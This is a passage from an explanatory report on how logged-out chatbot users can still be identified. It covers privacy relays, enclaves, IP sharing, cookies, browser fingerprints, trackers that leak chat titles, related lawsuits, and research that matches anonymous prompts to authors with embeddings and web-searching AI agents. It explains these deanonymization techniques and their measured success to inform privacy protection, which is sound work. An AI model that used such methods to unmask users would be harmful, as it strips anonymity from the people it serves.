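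Some data still leaves the enclave. If a model searches the web, the search terms can go to outside companies, according to Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ*. Uploaded images also travel outside the encrypted channel so a contractor can check them for child abuse material.

The choice of models is limited too. Duck.ai's strongest models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, require a paid subscription, and prompts sent to them are protected only by contract. The tenant has to choose between a stronger model and a provider that cannot read her question.

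### Other ways to separate the user from the question

In a Duck.ai text chat, DuckDuckGo handles both the user's IP address and her prompt, and hides the address from the model provider. Other designs also hide the address from the provider, but they differ in how much they reveal to intermediaries.

#### Apple's ChatGPT extension

Apple's ChatGPT extension lets people use ChatGPT through Siri and other device features, with or without a ChatGPT account. It is off until the user enables it. When someone uses it without an account, OpenAI receives the request and any attachments, along with the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*. Apple hides the IP address but passes on a general location based on it, partly so that OpenAI can prevent fraud. OpenAI therefore receives somewhat more information through Apple's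 extension than through Duck.ai, which passes on a city only if the user asks it to.

Apple says OpenAI must not store these requests unless the law requires it, and must not train on them. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple's integrations* says that the company doesn't receive the IP address, store the requests or use them for training. Apple records the number and approximate size of requests, and collects further information about those made through Siri.

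The user loses this protection if she connects a ChatGPT account. Her account settings then apply, and OpenAI may save the conversation and train on it. She also loses it if she continues a conversation in the ChatGPT app or on its website, where OpenAI's ordinary privacy policy applies.

#### Relays that cannot read the message

A relay can forward a message without reading it. The IETF standard *Oblivious HTTP* describes a system in which the user's device encrypts a message for its destination and sends it through a separate relay. The relay receives the user's IP address but cannot read the message, which the destination decrypts without seeing that address. Duck.ai's voice chat divides the information in much the same way. The companies running the relay and the destination could still identify the user by combining their records, so the protection depends on their staying independent.

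*ProxyGPT* (2024) replaces the single relay company with volunteers, who submit other people's prompts to chatbots through their own browsers. The chatbot company sees the volunteer instead of the person asking. The system is slower than using a chatbot directly, and the volunteer can read the prompt. If the tenant included her address, a stranger with no contract with her and no public reputation to protect would see it. Volunteers also take a risk, because the chatbot company may blame them if a prompt sent through their account breaks its rules.

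*ProxyGPT* compares this design with Duck.ai and with Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser, and criticises reliance on a single relay. Leo also works without an account and sends requests through Brave's servers, so its users have to trust Brave much as Duck.ai users have to trust DuckDuckGo.

#### Mix networks

A mix network protects against someone who can watch traffic across the whole network. A person who saw the tenant's laptop send a message to a relay, and the relay send one of the same size to OpenAI a moment later, could guess that the second message came from the tenant. A mix network prevents this by passing messages through several servers that each hold them for a random time. All messages are the same size, and users' devices constantly send dummy messages to hide the real ones.

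*Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (Liao, 2025) adapts this method to AI models in a design called funion. The user's device stores the encrypted prompt on one server, then gives a second server permission to fetch it. The user's identity stays hidden from the second server, which runs the model and leaves the answer on a third server for the user's device to collect.

Each question needs five round trips through the network, at an average of 1.8 seconds each, which adds about 9 seconds. Liao estimates that a 200-token answer would take 13 seconds instead of about 4. A 2,000-token answer would take about 48 seconds instead of 39, a difference a user might hardly notice. These figures are calculated from the published settings of an existing mix network and the speed of a Llama model, not measured on a working service.

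The time a model takes can reveal roughly how long its answer is. In funion, the user chooses a time limit in advance, and the server holds the answer until that limit even if the model finishes early. An observer then learns only the chosen limit and whether the model met it.

The server running the model still has to read the prompt, and Liao leaves that problem to other methods, such as enclaves. The design can also fail if certain servers work together. For example, someone who controlled both the server where a user enters the network and the servers that store her data could compare their records over many days and eventually guess which data was hers.

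Commercial providers also have reasons not to adopt such a system. Liao notes that they identify users to charge them, moderate what they do and train on their data. Blind tokens could solve the payment problem by proving that someone has paid without revealing who.

#### Hiding the content instead of the user

Services like Meta's Incognito Chat, introduced in May 2026, hide the content of a conversation from the company running the service, though the company may still know who is chatting and when. With most of Duck.ai's models, by contrast, the model provider can read the whole conversation but doesn't know who the user is.

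Whether hiding the user's IP address is enough depends on what the prompt contains. It may be enough for a tenant who asks a general question about eviction law, since thousands of people could have written the same prompt. If she pastes in a lease with her name and home address on it, hiding her IP address achieves little, and she needs a service that cannot read the lease. Duck.ai's Tinfoil models provide both protections, since Tinfoil can neither read the prompt nor see the user's IP address.

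### Whom the user has to trust, and what she can check

The table shows who learns what under each arrangement. "Duck.ai text chat" covers the models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Azure run.

| Arrangement | Who sees the user's IP address | Who can read or hear the prompt | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck.ai text chat | DuckDuckGo | DuckDuckGo and the provider | DuckDuckGo removes the address; the provider deletes the text |
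| Duck.ai with a Tinfoil model | DuckDuckGo | Possibly DuckDuckGo, but not Tinfoil | DuckDuckGo removes the address and uses a genuine enclave; the hardware is secure |
| Duck.ai voice chat | DuckDuckGo | OpenAI | OpenAI deletes the audio and doesn't use it to recognise her |
| Apple's extension without an account | Apple | Apple, at least through Siri, and OpenAI | Apple hides the address; OpenAI doesn't store the request |
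| ProxyGPT | Not the chatbot company | A volunteer and the chatbot company | The volunteer doesn't misuse the prompt |
| funion | The server where she enters the network | The server running the model | The servers don't combine what they know |

A user can check some of these claims on her own device. Her browser's developer tools show which servers the browser contacts, so she can confirm that a text chat goes to DuckDuckGo and not directly to OpenAI. Someone with technical skill can also read the code that encrypts a shared chat and check that the key isn't uploaded.

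Tinfoil's claims are the easiest to test from outside. Anyone can download its published releases and compare them with the public log. Its routing server lists the enclaves it currently accepts and any that failed its checks. But outsiders may not be able to connect directly to the model enclaves, and none of these records show that DuckDuckGo sent a particular prompt to an enclave.

A user cannot see whether DuckDuckGo discards her IP address, Apple hides it or OpenAI clears its cache, because this happens on the companies' servers. She can ask a Duck.ai model which date, time zone and city it has been given. If the answer includes her town when the location setting is off and she hasn't mentioned it, she has reason to worry. An answer without her town is only weak evidence that the model wasn't given it, because models' answers about their instructions aren't always accurate.

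## What IP addresses, cookies and browser fingerprints reveal

Logging out keeps the tenant's name from being attached to her question, and a privacy relay also hides her IP address from the model provider. How much either step protects her depends on how precisely these signals identify one person. An IP address, for example, may be used by one household or shared by thousands of strangers.

### What an IP address reveals

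Internet providers receive IP addresses in blocks, and public registries list the organisation that holds each block. Anyone who has a user's IP address can look up their internet provider, or see that they are connecting from a university or company with its own addresses. Commercial databases also match IP addresses to places. They usually get the country right but are less reliable about the town.

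Network operators give many addresses a public name, which may contain further clues. Giotsas and Fayed quote a name containing the word "mobile" in *One IP address, many users*, a study the internet company Cloudflare published in October 2025. Someone who looked up that address would learn that the visitor was probably on a phone network.

None of this reveals who the visitor is. Normally only the internet provider's records show which subscriber had an address at a given time.

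A home connection can keep its IP address for weeks or months. In *Don't Count Me Out* (2020), Mishra, Laperdrix and colleagues recorded the addresses of 2,230 people over 111 days and found that 87 percent kept at least one address for more than a month. Some internet providers reassign addresses much more often, so Giotsas and Fayed analysed their data in 24-hour periods.

Suppose the tenant asks ChatGPT a question on Monday, deletes her cookies, and asks another on Thursday. Both questions probably come from the same IP address, so OpenAI could guess that one household sent them.

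### How one address can serve thousands of people

The devices in the tenant's home can share one address because her router keeps track of which device made each request. Cloudflare compares this to an office building with one street address, where someone at the front desk sorts the mail.

Many internet providers share addresses on a larger scale through carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which puts hundreds or even thousands of subscribers behind one address. They do this because IPv4, the older version of the internet's addressing system, has only 4.3 billion addresses, and the regional registries had run out of unallocated ones by the early 2010s. The newer version, IPv6, has far more, but many networks have been slow to adopt it. Subscribers don't choose CGNAT and usually don't know about it.

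#### Cloudflare's measurements

An ordinary web request contains nothing that shows how many people use its address. Giotsas and Fayed therefore trained a machine-learning model to recognise shared addresses. They began with addresses they could classify from other evidence:

- **CGNAT:** more than 200,000 addresses. The researchers traced the path of internet traffic from over 9,000 measurement devices to look for a second layer of address translation. They also searched public address names and registry records for terms such as "cgnat".
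- **VPNs and proxies:** 180,000 addresses. A VPN sends a customer's traffic through the VPN company's servers, so websites see that company's address. The researchers took these addresses from public directories and from VPN services they subscribed to.
- **Single subscribers:** close to 900,000 addresses.

The model then used a 1 percent sample of the requests that reached Cloudflare to find differences between addresses. Thousands of people behind one address use many kinds of browser and visit many unrelated sites, while a single program can send just as many requests with little variety. The model also used data from neighbouring addresses, because internet providers tend to use whole blocks for CGNAT, while VPN addresses are more scattered.

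Giotsas and Fayed trained the model on 70 percent of the data and tested it on the rest, keeping neighbouring addresses in the same set. It classified 98 percent of the test addresses correctly. Most errors were VPN or proxy addresses that it classified as CGNAT. The result depends on the original labels, though, and some came from records that network operators update by hand and that may have been out of date.

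#### Who shares an address

IP address sharing is most common where internet use grew late. Organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses decades ago, which left fewer for Africa and much of Asia. Giotsas and Fayed found that African providers relied more on CGNAT and put more users behind each address. Many networks with more addresses than users also had CGNAT, so scarcity isn't the only reason for sharing.

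A chatbot provider that treats each IP address as one person would make more mistakes in Lagos than in Toronto. Website operators already seem to make this mistake. Cloudflare's customers limited requests from carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT) addresses, which many users share, three times as often as requests from other addresses, although the CGNAT traffic was no more likely to come from bots.

The tenant can make her IP address less identifying by using her phone's mobile connection, where she may be one of a thousand people behind an address instead of one of two at home. A VPN has a similar effect, but the VPN company sees her home IP address, and websites can often tell she is using a VPN because directories list many VPN addresses.

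### How a cookie links visits

A cookie identifies a browser more precisely than an IP address does, because a site can give each browser a different random value. If the tenant uses ChatGPT at home on Monday and in a café on Tuesday, OpenAI receives the same cookie from two addresses and can link the visits.

A cookie identifies a browser rather than the person using it. A user's phone and laptop have different cookies, and if her partner opens the same browser on her laptop, it sends the same cookie as when she uses it.

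Deleting a cookie may not stop a company from linking a user's earlier and later requests. For example, a browser might send one request with the old cookie at 9:00 and another with a new cookie at 9:02, both from the same IP address and with the same browser details. A company that kept records of both could reasonably guess that they came from the same browser.

### What goes into a browser fingerprint

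*CPU-Auth* (2026), a paper on recognising devices by the behaviour of their processors, describes a good fingerprint as unique, meaning that two devices rarely share one, and stable, meaning that it stays the same over time and despite attempts to change it.

Some parts of a browser fingerprint arrive with every request:

- **User agent:** a line of text that identifies the browser, its version and the operating system.
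- **Language:** the user's preferred languages, in order, which the browser sends in a header called Accept-Language.

A website needs to run a script in the browser to learn others:

- **Screen:** its width, height and colour depth.
- **Fonts:** a script can display text in many fonts and measure its width to find out which fonts the device has.
- **Graphics:** a script can make the browser draw a hidden picture, using browser features called Canvas and WebGL. Different graphics chips, drivers and fonts produce slightly different pixels. The script reduces the picture to a short hash, which it can compare with hashes from other visits.

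The number of sites that fingerprint browsers is hard to measure. *Beyond the Crawl* (2025) compared automated scans of 3,000 popular websites with the browsing of 30 people over ten weeks. The scans missed 45 percent of the fingerprinting sites that the people encountered. Scanning programs often couldn't log in or get past bot checks, and some fingerprinting scripts ran only after a person did something on the page. Chatbot sites also have logins, bot checks and pages that users interact with, so an automated scan that finds no fingerprinting on a chatbot's home page is weak evidence that the service doesn't fingerprint users.

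### Measuring a fingerprint in bits

Researchers use bits to measure how much a browser fingerprint reveals. A value found in a fraction *p* of browsers carries −log₂(*p*) bits of identifying information. Each bit halves the number of browsers that could have sent the request. A setting found in half of all browsers carries 1 bit, and a fingerprint found in 1 browser in 1,024 carries 10 bits.

An observer needs log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, bits of identifying information to single out one user in a city with 10,000 chatbot users. A 10-bit fingerprint would leave about ten possible users, and the observer would need another 3.3 bits from a different source.

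Bits from separate properties add up only if the properties are independent. Suppose that 1 browser in 16 is set to French and 1 in 16 is in the Paris time zone. Each fact carries 4 bits, and the two together would carry 8 if they were unrelated. But most browsers set to French may also be in the Paris time zone, and then learning the time zone adds much less than 4 bits.

An IP address and a fingerprint can also reveal far more together than separately. Suppose 1,000 subscribers share the tenant's mobile address. If 1 browser in 1,024 has her fingerprint, then on average about one other subscriber would have it too. OpenAI could then often link her visits despite the shared address. She would be harder to pick out if many of the other subscribers had the same model of phone.

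### Why studies disagree about unique browsers

For *How Unique Is Your Web Browser?* (2010), Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, invited people to test their browsers on a website called Panopticlick. Of the 470,161 fingerprints collected, 83.6 percent were unique. Among browsers with Flash or Java, two add-ons common at the time, 94.2 percent were unique. Eckersley estimated that the average fingerprint carried at least 18.1 bits of identifying information, which means a randomly chosen browser would share its fingerprint with at most about 1 in 287,000 others.

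*Hiding in the Crowd* (Gómez-Boix, Laperdrix and Baudry, 2018) found a far lower share of unique browser fingerprints. Of the 2,067,942 fingerprints collected from visitors to one of the most popular websites in France, 33.6 percent were unique. The share was 35.7 percent for desktop and laptop computers and 18.5 percent for mobile devices.

Part of the difference comes from sample size. A fingerprint counts as unique if no other browser in the sample has it, so a given fingerprint is less likely to be unique in a larger sample. Suppose that 1 browser in 500,000 has a certain fingerprint. A browser with that fingerprint has about a 39 percent chance of being the only one in a sample as large as Eckersley's, but less than a 2 percent chance in one as large as the French sample.

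The studies also sampled different groups of people. Panopticlick attracted visitors who were curious about privacy and who may have been more likely to have unusual browsers or settings. The French site had a general audience, most of whom presumably used the same language and time zone. Sample size can't explain the whole difference, because two years before the French study, Laperdrix and colleagues found that 89.4 percent of 118,934 fingerprints were unique on a test site much like Panopticlick.

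Browsers had also changed by the time of the French study. Their makers were phasing out Flash and Java, which gave websites long lists of fonts and other details. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, concludes that it is still unclear whether findings about uniqueness apply to other devices, other populations or everyday browsing. Neither 84 percent nor 34 percent is therefore a reliable estimate of the chance that the tenant's browser is unique.

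#### Fingerprints that change

A unique fingerprint is of little use to a website if it changes before the next visit. According to *SoK*, 80 percent of browser fingerprints change within ten days. Even an automatic update changes the fingerprint, because it changes the version number in the user agent.

A small change to a browser's fingerprint doesn't always stop a company from linking its visits. If the browser's version goes up by one while its fonts, screen and graphics stay the same, the company can guess that it is the same browser. Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *FP-STALKER* with data from 1,905 browsers, and their method could follow a browser for 54 days on average. Someone who deletes her cookies every week might therefore be tracked for longer than she expects.

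#### What browsers do about fingerprinting

Browser makers have two main defences against fingerprinting. They can make all their users look alike, as the Tor Browser does, or change some properties at random so that a fingerprint doesn't match from one visit to the next, as Brave does.

Mozilla reported in November 2025 that new protections in its Firefox browser had cut the share of users who look unique to trackers by almost half. Firefox adds small random changes to pictures when a script tries to read them, and it hides fonts that the user has installed. At first, these protections applied only in private windows and in strict mode, so many Firefox users didn't have them.

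Defences that withhold browser details can't hide an IP address. They may also make a user easier to recognise if few other people use them, because the pattern of missing details is itself unusual.

### Grouping conversations without accounts

WildChat is a public collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through a free chatbot. Because users didn't have to register, researchers must use technical data to work out which conversations came from the same person.

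In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied whether prompts can reveal who wrote them. To do this, they treated conversations as the work of one user if the hashed IP address, Accept-Language header and user agent all matched. Hashing hides the address but doesn't prevent linking, because the same address always produces the same hash. After removing duplicates and keeping only conversations with three recent models, they had 172,509 conversations from 25,357 supposed users, or about seven each.

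This method can split one person into several users. If the tenant talked to the chatbot on her laptop and then on her phone, the user agent would differ even if both devices were on her home network. Her laptop would also look like a new user after she took it to a café or an update changed the browser's version number.

Identifying users by IP address, user agent and language setting can also merge several people into one. An office might give all its staff the same laptops, with the same browser version and language, behind one IP address, so every employee would have the same three values. Strangers on a mobile network could also be merged. If 1,000 subscribers share an address and 150 of them have the same user agent and language setting, the method would treat all 150 as one person.

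Pham and colleagues found nearly identical openings or endings in conversations from several supposed users. They checked some by hand, concluded that bots had sent most of them, and removed those conversations.

Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their method can split one person across several labels, and argue that this could only make their attack on anonymity look less successful. They are probably right, because matching a conversation to the right person under the wrong label counts as a failure. Merging two people under one label is more worrying. If two colleagues who write about the same project share a label, the attack could match one person's prompt to the other's and still count as a success. Nobody can tell from these three values how often this happened.

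Splitting one person into several identities makes a chatbot company overestimate its number of visitors and lose track of returning ones. Merging several people into one identity could lead it to hold the tenant responsible for something her neighbour wrote. WildChat's identities contain no cookie or graphics fingerprint, and a company that used either could distinguish more of the people who share an address.

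### Trackers on chatbot pages

Companies other than the model provider may also receive these signals. Websites often include code from other companies to count visitors or measure advertising. This code makes the visitor's browser contact those companies directly, which gives them the visitor's IP address and browser details and lets them use their own cookies.

#### How conversations reach other companies

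On most websites, a tracker records the page's title, such as "Men's Running Shoes", and its address. A chatbot often titles each conversation with a summary of the user's question, so the tracker collects that summary. If the tenant's chat is titled "Eviction after calling police", an advertising company could learn her problem without receiving her prompt.

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) studied 42 chatbot sites in May 2026. They submitted the same prompts to the general-purpose services and recorded every request the browser made to another company. They also used a modified browser that logged which scripts read which parts of the page.

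In a study of 42 services, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent the user's exact words. You.com put the prompt in the web address of the page, where any tracker could read it. On Writesonic and ZenoChat, Microsoft's Clarity tool, which records what happens on a page so that the site's owner can replay a visit, copied the prompt from the text box before the service had created a title.

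Google received more than 40 percent of the tracker requests from the 25 general-purpose chatbots. Google, Microsoft, ByteDance and Meta together received over 70 percent. The other 17 services, which specialised in education, health or law, sent about 40 percent of their traffic to trackers, compared with 22 percent for the general-purpose chatbots. In tests, some health services passed on a prompt about anxiety and trouble sleeping, and some legal services passed on questions about immigration status.

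*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular chatbots with a single prompt, "pregnancy test near me". Seventeen shared information with at least one other company. Fifteen shared the conversation's web address or identifier, which lets the recipient recognise the same chat again but doesn't reveal its subject. Three sent Clarity, Microsoft's analytics service, readable text from both the prompt and the answer.

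Jazlan and colleagues may have missed some exposures because they sent only one prompt and left. Bekos and colleagues examined nine services more closely and found that six revealed a title or prompt as soon as the user submitted a question. All nine did so when the user opened an earlier conversation. A logged-out ChatGPT user has no earlier conversations to open, so she would trigger fewer of these disclosures if the site worked this way.

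Neither study is a reliable guide to how a chatbot behaves today. Bekos and colleagues tested from the eastern United States and accepted all cookie requests, and a visitor elsewhere might have encountered fewer trackers. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers in question before the study was published. TheLawGPT fixed its settings after the researchers reported the problem.

Users could not have relied on privacy policies for a warning either. Jazlan and colleagues report that the policies of Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn all named some of the companies that received data but left out Microsoft Clarity, the one that received the text of conversations.

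#### Whether trackers know who the user is

Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that revealed titles or prompts to trackers in the study by Bekos and colleagues, 11 also sent a tracker the user's email address. On eight of them, the same company received both the email address and the titles or prompts. In six of those cases, the researchers found a way the company could link the two, because both were in one request or came with the same identifier. They found no such identifier for the other two, Kimi and PolyBuzz, but noted that the company could still make a probable match through the IP address or browser fingerprint.

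Some services sent a hash of the email address instead of the address itself. This offers little protection from a large advertising company, which can hash the addresses it already knows and look for a match.

A logged-out user avoids part of this problem, since she hasn't given the chatbot an email address. But she may still be signed in to Google or Facebook in the same browser. If the page contains a tracker from Google or Meta, and the browser sends the cookie from her account, that company can connect the chat to her name even though the chatbot company doesn't know who she is.

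Safari and Firefox have built-in protections against such tracking, but Chrome had no comparable protection when Jazlan and colleagues ran their tests. Both studies mostly used registered accounts, so they don't show how often trackers recognise logged-out visitors.

Jazlan and colleagues also tried the private or temporary chats that seven of the services offered. Five services still contacted other companies, but none sent them the user's identity or anything from the conversation. For a ChatGPT user who worries mainly about advertisers rather than OpenAI, a temporary chat may be as good as logging out.

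#### Lawsuits over trackers

Users began suing chatbot companies over trackers in 2026. In a suit filed that March, David Noel accused Perplexity of sending complete and partial transcripts of his conversations to Meta and Google, even in Incognito mode, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing. PPC Land reported that he had used Perplexity both as a guest and with an account. Noel withdrew the suit on 1 May, before any of the three companies had responded to the substance of his claims, and he can sue again.

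Four days later Saje Lim filed a similar suit against OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026) called it one of the first federal cases about disclosing what people tell chatbots. Lim also withdrew, on 13 May, according to the newsletter p4sc4l.

That same day another Californian, Amargo Couture, sued OpenAI on behalf of everyone in the United States who had entered a query on ChatGPT's website. PPC Land reported that her complaint includes a recording of network traffic in which the title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" was sent to Meta along with Facebook cookies. One of these cookies, "c_user", contains a person's unencrypted Facebook ID, which anyone can use to open that person's public profile. Couture had Facebook and Google accounts and used them in the same browser as ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing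 Queries To Meta, Google*.

The complaint also alleges that Google received the conversation's title and a hash of the user's email address. The email allegation could apply only to people who had logged in, but the Facebook cookies don't depend on a ChatGPT account.

Tests by Bekos and colleagues support some of these claims. In May 2026, they found that ChatGPT's page sent conversation titles to Meta and email addresses to Google. But they list only Meta as receiving ChatGPT conversation titles, whereas Couture alleges that Google received them too. OpenAI may have changed its trackers in the meantime, or the two tests may have used different settings.

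OpenAI asked the court in August to dismiss an amended version of the suit. It argued that Couture had agreed to its terms and privacy policy, which state that it may disclose users' prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). It also argued that she was trying to portray ordinary analytics and marketing tools as eavesdropping devices (MLex, *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping*, 2026). Both arguments are about whether the sharing was legal, not whether it took place. The judge tentatively scheduled a hearing for 2 November (Drecksler, *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit*, 2026).

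### Which company receives which signal

The table shows what each company can receive when the tenant types a question. If she signs in to ChatGPT, OpenAI receives everything in the second column plus her account details. The third column applies to any chatbot site that includes another company's tracker.

| Signal | OpenAI, when she is logged out | A tracker on a chatbot's page | DuckDuckGo, when she uses Duck.ai | The model provider behind Duck.ai |
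|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| User agent and language header | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cookies | OpenAI's own | The tracker's own, perhaps from an account in her name | DuckDuckGo's own, if it sets any | None |
| Screen, fonts and graphics | If OpenAI runs a script to read them | If the tracker reads them | If DuckDuckGo runs a script to read them | No |
| Question | Full text | Sometimes the title or full text | Full text, except possibly with Tinfoil models | Full text, readable only inside the enclave with Tinfoil models |

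Duck.ai, Gemini and Meta AI were the three services whose pages contacted no other companies in tests by Jazlan and colleagues. That result means less for Gemini and Meta AI, because Google and Meta run large advertising businesses themselves. Gemini, for example, sent the page title to Google Analytics, which the researchers didn't count as a third party because Google owns both.

The time zone that DuckDuckGo passes to the model provider reveals little by itself. If 1 in 8 Duck.ai users live in the tenant's time zone, it provides only 3 bits of identifying information.

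If the tenant prefers to use ChatGPT logged out, she can do so in a separate browser where she never signs in to Google or Facebook, so that their trackers find no account cookie. She could also block trackers altogether, which Bekos and colleagues say would have prevented the leaks they observed.

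## What the text of prompts reveals about its author

A tracker blocker keeps the tenant's question from advertising companies, and a privacy relay keeps her IP address from the model provider. The provider still reads the question, unless the model runs in protected hardware. The facts she states, the subjects she returns to and the way she writes can identify her.

### Facts, subjects and style

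People often state identifying facts without meaning to. A tenant may leave out her name but mention her employer, or paste in a letter with her landlord's name at the bottom. Software can also infer facts that nobody stated. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes AutoProfiler, a group of AI agents that build a profile of a pseudonymous user from their Reddit or Twitter posts.

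Recurring subjects can link conversations that contain no names. If someone asks about the same rare illness in March and again in June, the provider could guess that one person wrote both questions. It could make the same guess about a developer who keeps asking about one unusual program.

Writing style is harder to notice and change than names are. It includes spelling mistakes, punctuation, favourite phrases and sentence length, which remain in a user's prompts even after she deletes every name.

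### Matching anonymous chats to known users

Pham and colleagues built PromptAnonBench to test how well a provider could identify users from such clues in real chatbot conversations. They assume that the provider answers every request faithfully but wants to know who sent it, and that an honest relay removes IP addresses, names and timing. The provider has identified conversations for comparison only from relay users who have also chatted with it under their own accounts.

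If the tenant used ChatGPT with an account for a year and then switched to Duck.ai, OpenAI could compare her new questions with her old ones. If she never had an account, any account OpenAI matched to her question would be somebody else's.

#### The conversations

Most of the conversations came from WildChat, where the researchers used technical data to tell users apart. SWE-Chat supplied 3,989 conversations between 146 software developers and AI coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Code. The median conversation contains only 45 words from the user in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat.

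The publishers of both collections had already filtered out the personal details they could detect. Pham and colleagues also removed file paths, web addresses, GitHub usernames and repository names from SWE-Chat. The test therefore measures what subjects and style reveal about people more than what they reveal by typing their own names.

The researchers treated the newest quarter of each collection as anonymous and drew the identified conversations from the older three quarters. This simulates all the users switching to a relay on the same day.

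#### How embeddings find a match

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that DuckDuckGo also uses to study prompts, let a computer compare the meaning of two texts. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 turns each conversation into 3,072 numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Conversations with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. For two embeddings *a* and *b*, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

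cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the simplest attack, the provider finds the identified conversation closest to the anonymous one and guesses that the same person wrote both. If the two aren't similar enough, the provider treats the author as unknown.

Two rates describe how well this works:

- **Detection rate:** the share of known users who have at least one anonymous conversation matched to the right account.
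- **False acceptance rate:** the share of unknown users who have at least one conversation matched to somebody's account.

A provider that accepts weaker matches raises both rates.

#### What the provider could match

At a false acceptance rate of 10 percent, the attacks detected about 50 to 75 percent of the known SWE-Chat users. Random guessing detected no more than 5 percent. On WildChat they detected up to about 10 percent, compared with at most 1 percent for guessing. In one case the attack searched more than 40,000 candidates and linked two WildChat conversations written five months apart.

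The SWE-Chat result is based on only about 30 known users. Developers also tend to work on one project for months, so the attack may often have recognised the project rather than the person's style. WildChat had 500 to 1,500 known users, depending on the test, and is probably a better guide to ordinary chatbot use.

Pham and colleagues also tried counting common sequences of four characters, which capture spelling and punctuation as well as vocabulary. On WildChat, this older method could match embeddings and slightly outperform them when the provider accepted fewer false matches. A provider therefore doesn't need an advanced AI model to try matching prompts by author.

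The attacks were less successful with older data, though they still did much better than guessing. The subjects people write about change over time, and so does the mix of known and unknown users. More identified conversations didn't necessarily help, because they also brought more accounts to confuse with one another. Longer conversations tended to be easier to match when the attacks used embeddings.

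#### Linking without a known account

A provider can also group anonymous conversations by author without knowing who any of the authors are. Pham and colleagues scored this with BCubed F, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a conversation's group that its author really wrote, and recall is the share of the author's conversations that ended up in that group. The researchers average each over all conversations and combine the averages:

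F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the tenant wrote twelve conversations, and six of them are in a group of ten. For those six, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.5, which gives an F of about 0.55. The real attacks scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, while simple baselines such as random groups scored 0.1 to 0.3.

Grouping conversations matters even to someone who never had an account. If the provider groups the tenant's eviction question with another in which she mentions her workplace, the set of people she could be gets smaller, even though some of the conversations in the group will belong to strangers.

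### Why a match is weak evidence against a person

A false acceptance rate of 10 percent may sound low, but its effect depends on how many users are unknown. As an illustration, suppose a relay has 10,000 users, of whom the provider knows 1,000 from their accounts. With a detection rate of 10 percent and a false acceptance rate of 10 percent, the provider gets:

- 1,000 known users × 10 percent = 100 correct matches
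- 9,000 unknown users × 10 percent = 900 false matches

Only one match in ten is correct. Even with a detection rate of 60 percent, as in the SWE-Chat tests, there would be 600 correct matches and 900 false ones. The example also overstates the provider's accuracy, because it leaves out known users matched to the wrong account.

At a detection rate of 10 percent, which yields 100 correct matches, the provider could make only about 11 false matches among the 9,000 unknown users if 90 percent of its matches are to be right. That is a false acceptance rate of roughly 0.12 percent, and a threshold that strict would probably also lose many of the correct matches.

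The result reverses if the provider already knows most of the relay's users. With 9,000 known users and 1,000 unknown, the same rates give 900 correct matches and 100 false ones. OpenAI may be closer to this case, since ChatGPT has a billion users a week. But OpenAI would have to pick the right account from far more candidates than in these tests, so its detection rate would probably fall.

The 100 people whom the provider matched correctly have lost real privacy. Even a poor match may be useful for choosing an ad, because an advertiser can tolerate many wrong guesses, but a provider that wanted to punish someone could not. In the first example, if it suspended the account behind each match, 900 of the 1,000 suspensions would be based on something the account holder didn't write. The tenant who never had an account wouldn't be affected, but a stranger who writes about similar problems might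 be suspended in her place.

#### When the attacker can afford to abstain

A better attack can partly overcome this problem by naming someone only when it is very confident. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on Reddit users. They split each user's comments into two profiles a year apart and asked language models to match them. They estimate that if the attack answered only when confident enough for 90 percent of its answers to be right, it would still find about 9 percent of the users who had a second profile, even if only one user in 10,000 had one.

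The estimate is uncertain because it depends on a very low rate of false matches. To be right 90 percent of the time when matches are that rare, the attack could wrongly name only about one unmatched user in a million. Lermen and colleagues tested 5,000 such users, so the figure depends on having seen no false match among them. The profiles could also contain hundreds of comments, far more than most people would type into a chatbot in one sitting. Pham and colleagues had language models re-rank their matches for prompts, but early tests showed no improvement.

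### Finding a name with a language model

PromptAnonBench matches anonymous text to an account. Other research from 2026 uses anonymous text to search for the author's name, which is closer to tracing someone.

#### Searching the web

Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

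The researchers then built a system that could handle more people. A language model extracts facts from the posts, embeddings find the most similar profiles, and stronger models choose among the best candidates and rate their own confidence. They tested it by searching about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those belonging to the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. With 99 percent of its answers correct, the system found 45.1 percent of the accounts, compared with 0.1 percent for an older statistical method.

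These users had publicly linked their accounts, so they may have been less careful than someone trying to stay anonymous. People who wrote more were also easier to find. In a separate test on film discussions, the system found 3.1 percent of the Reddit users who had mentioned one film in both halves of their posts and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

#### The Anthropic interviews

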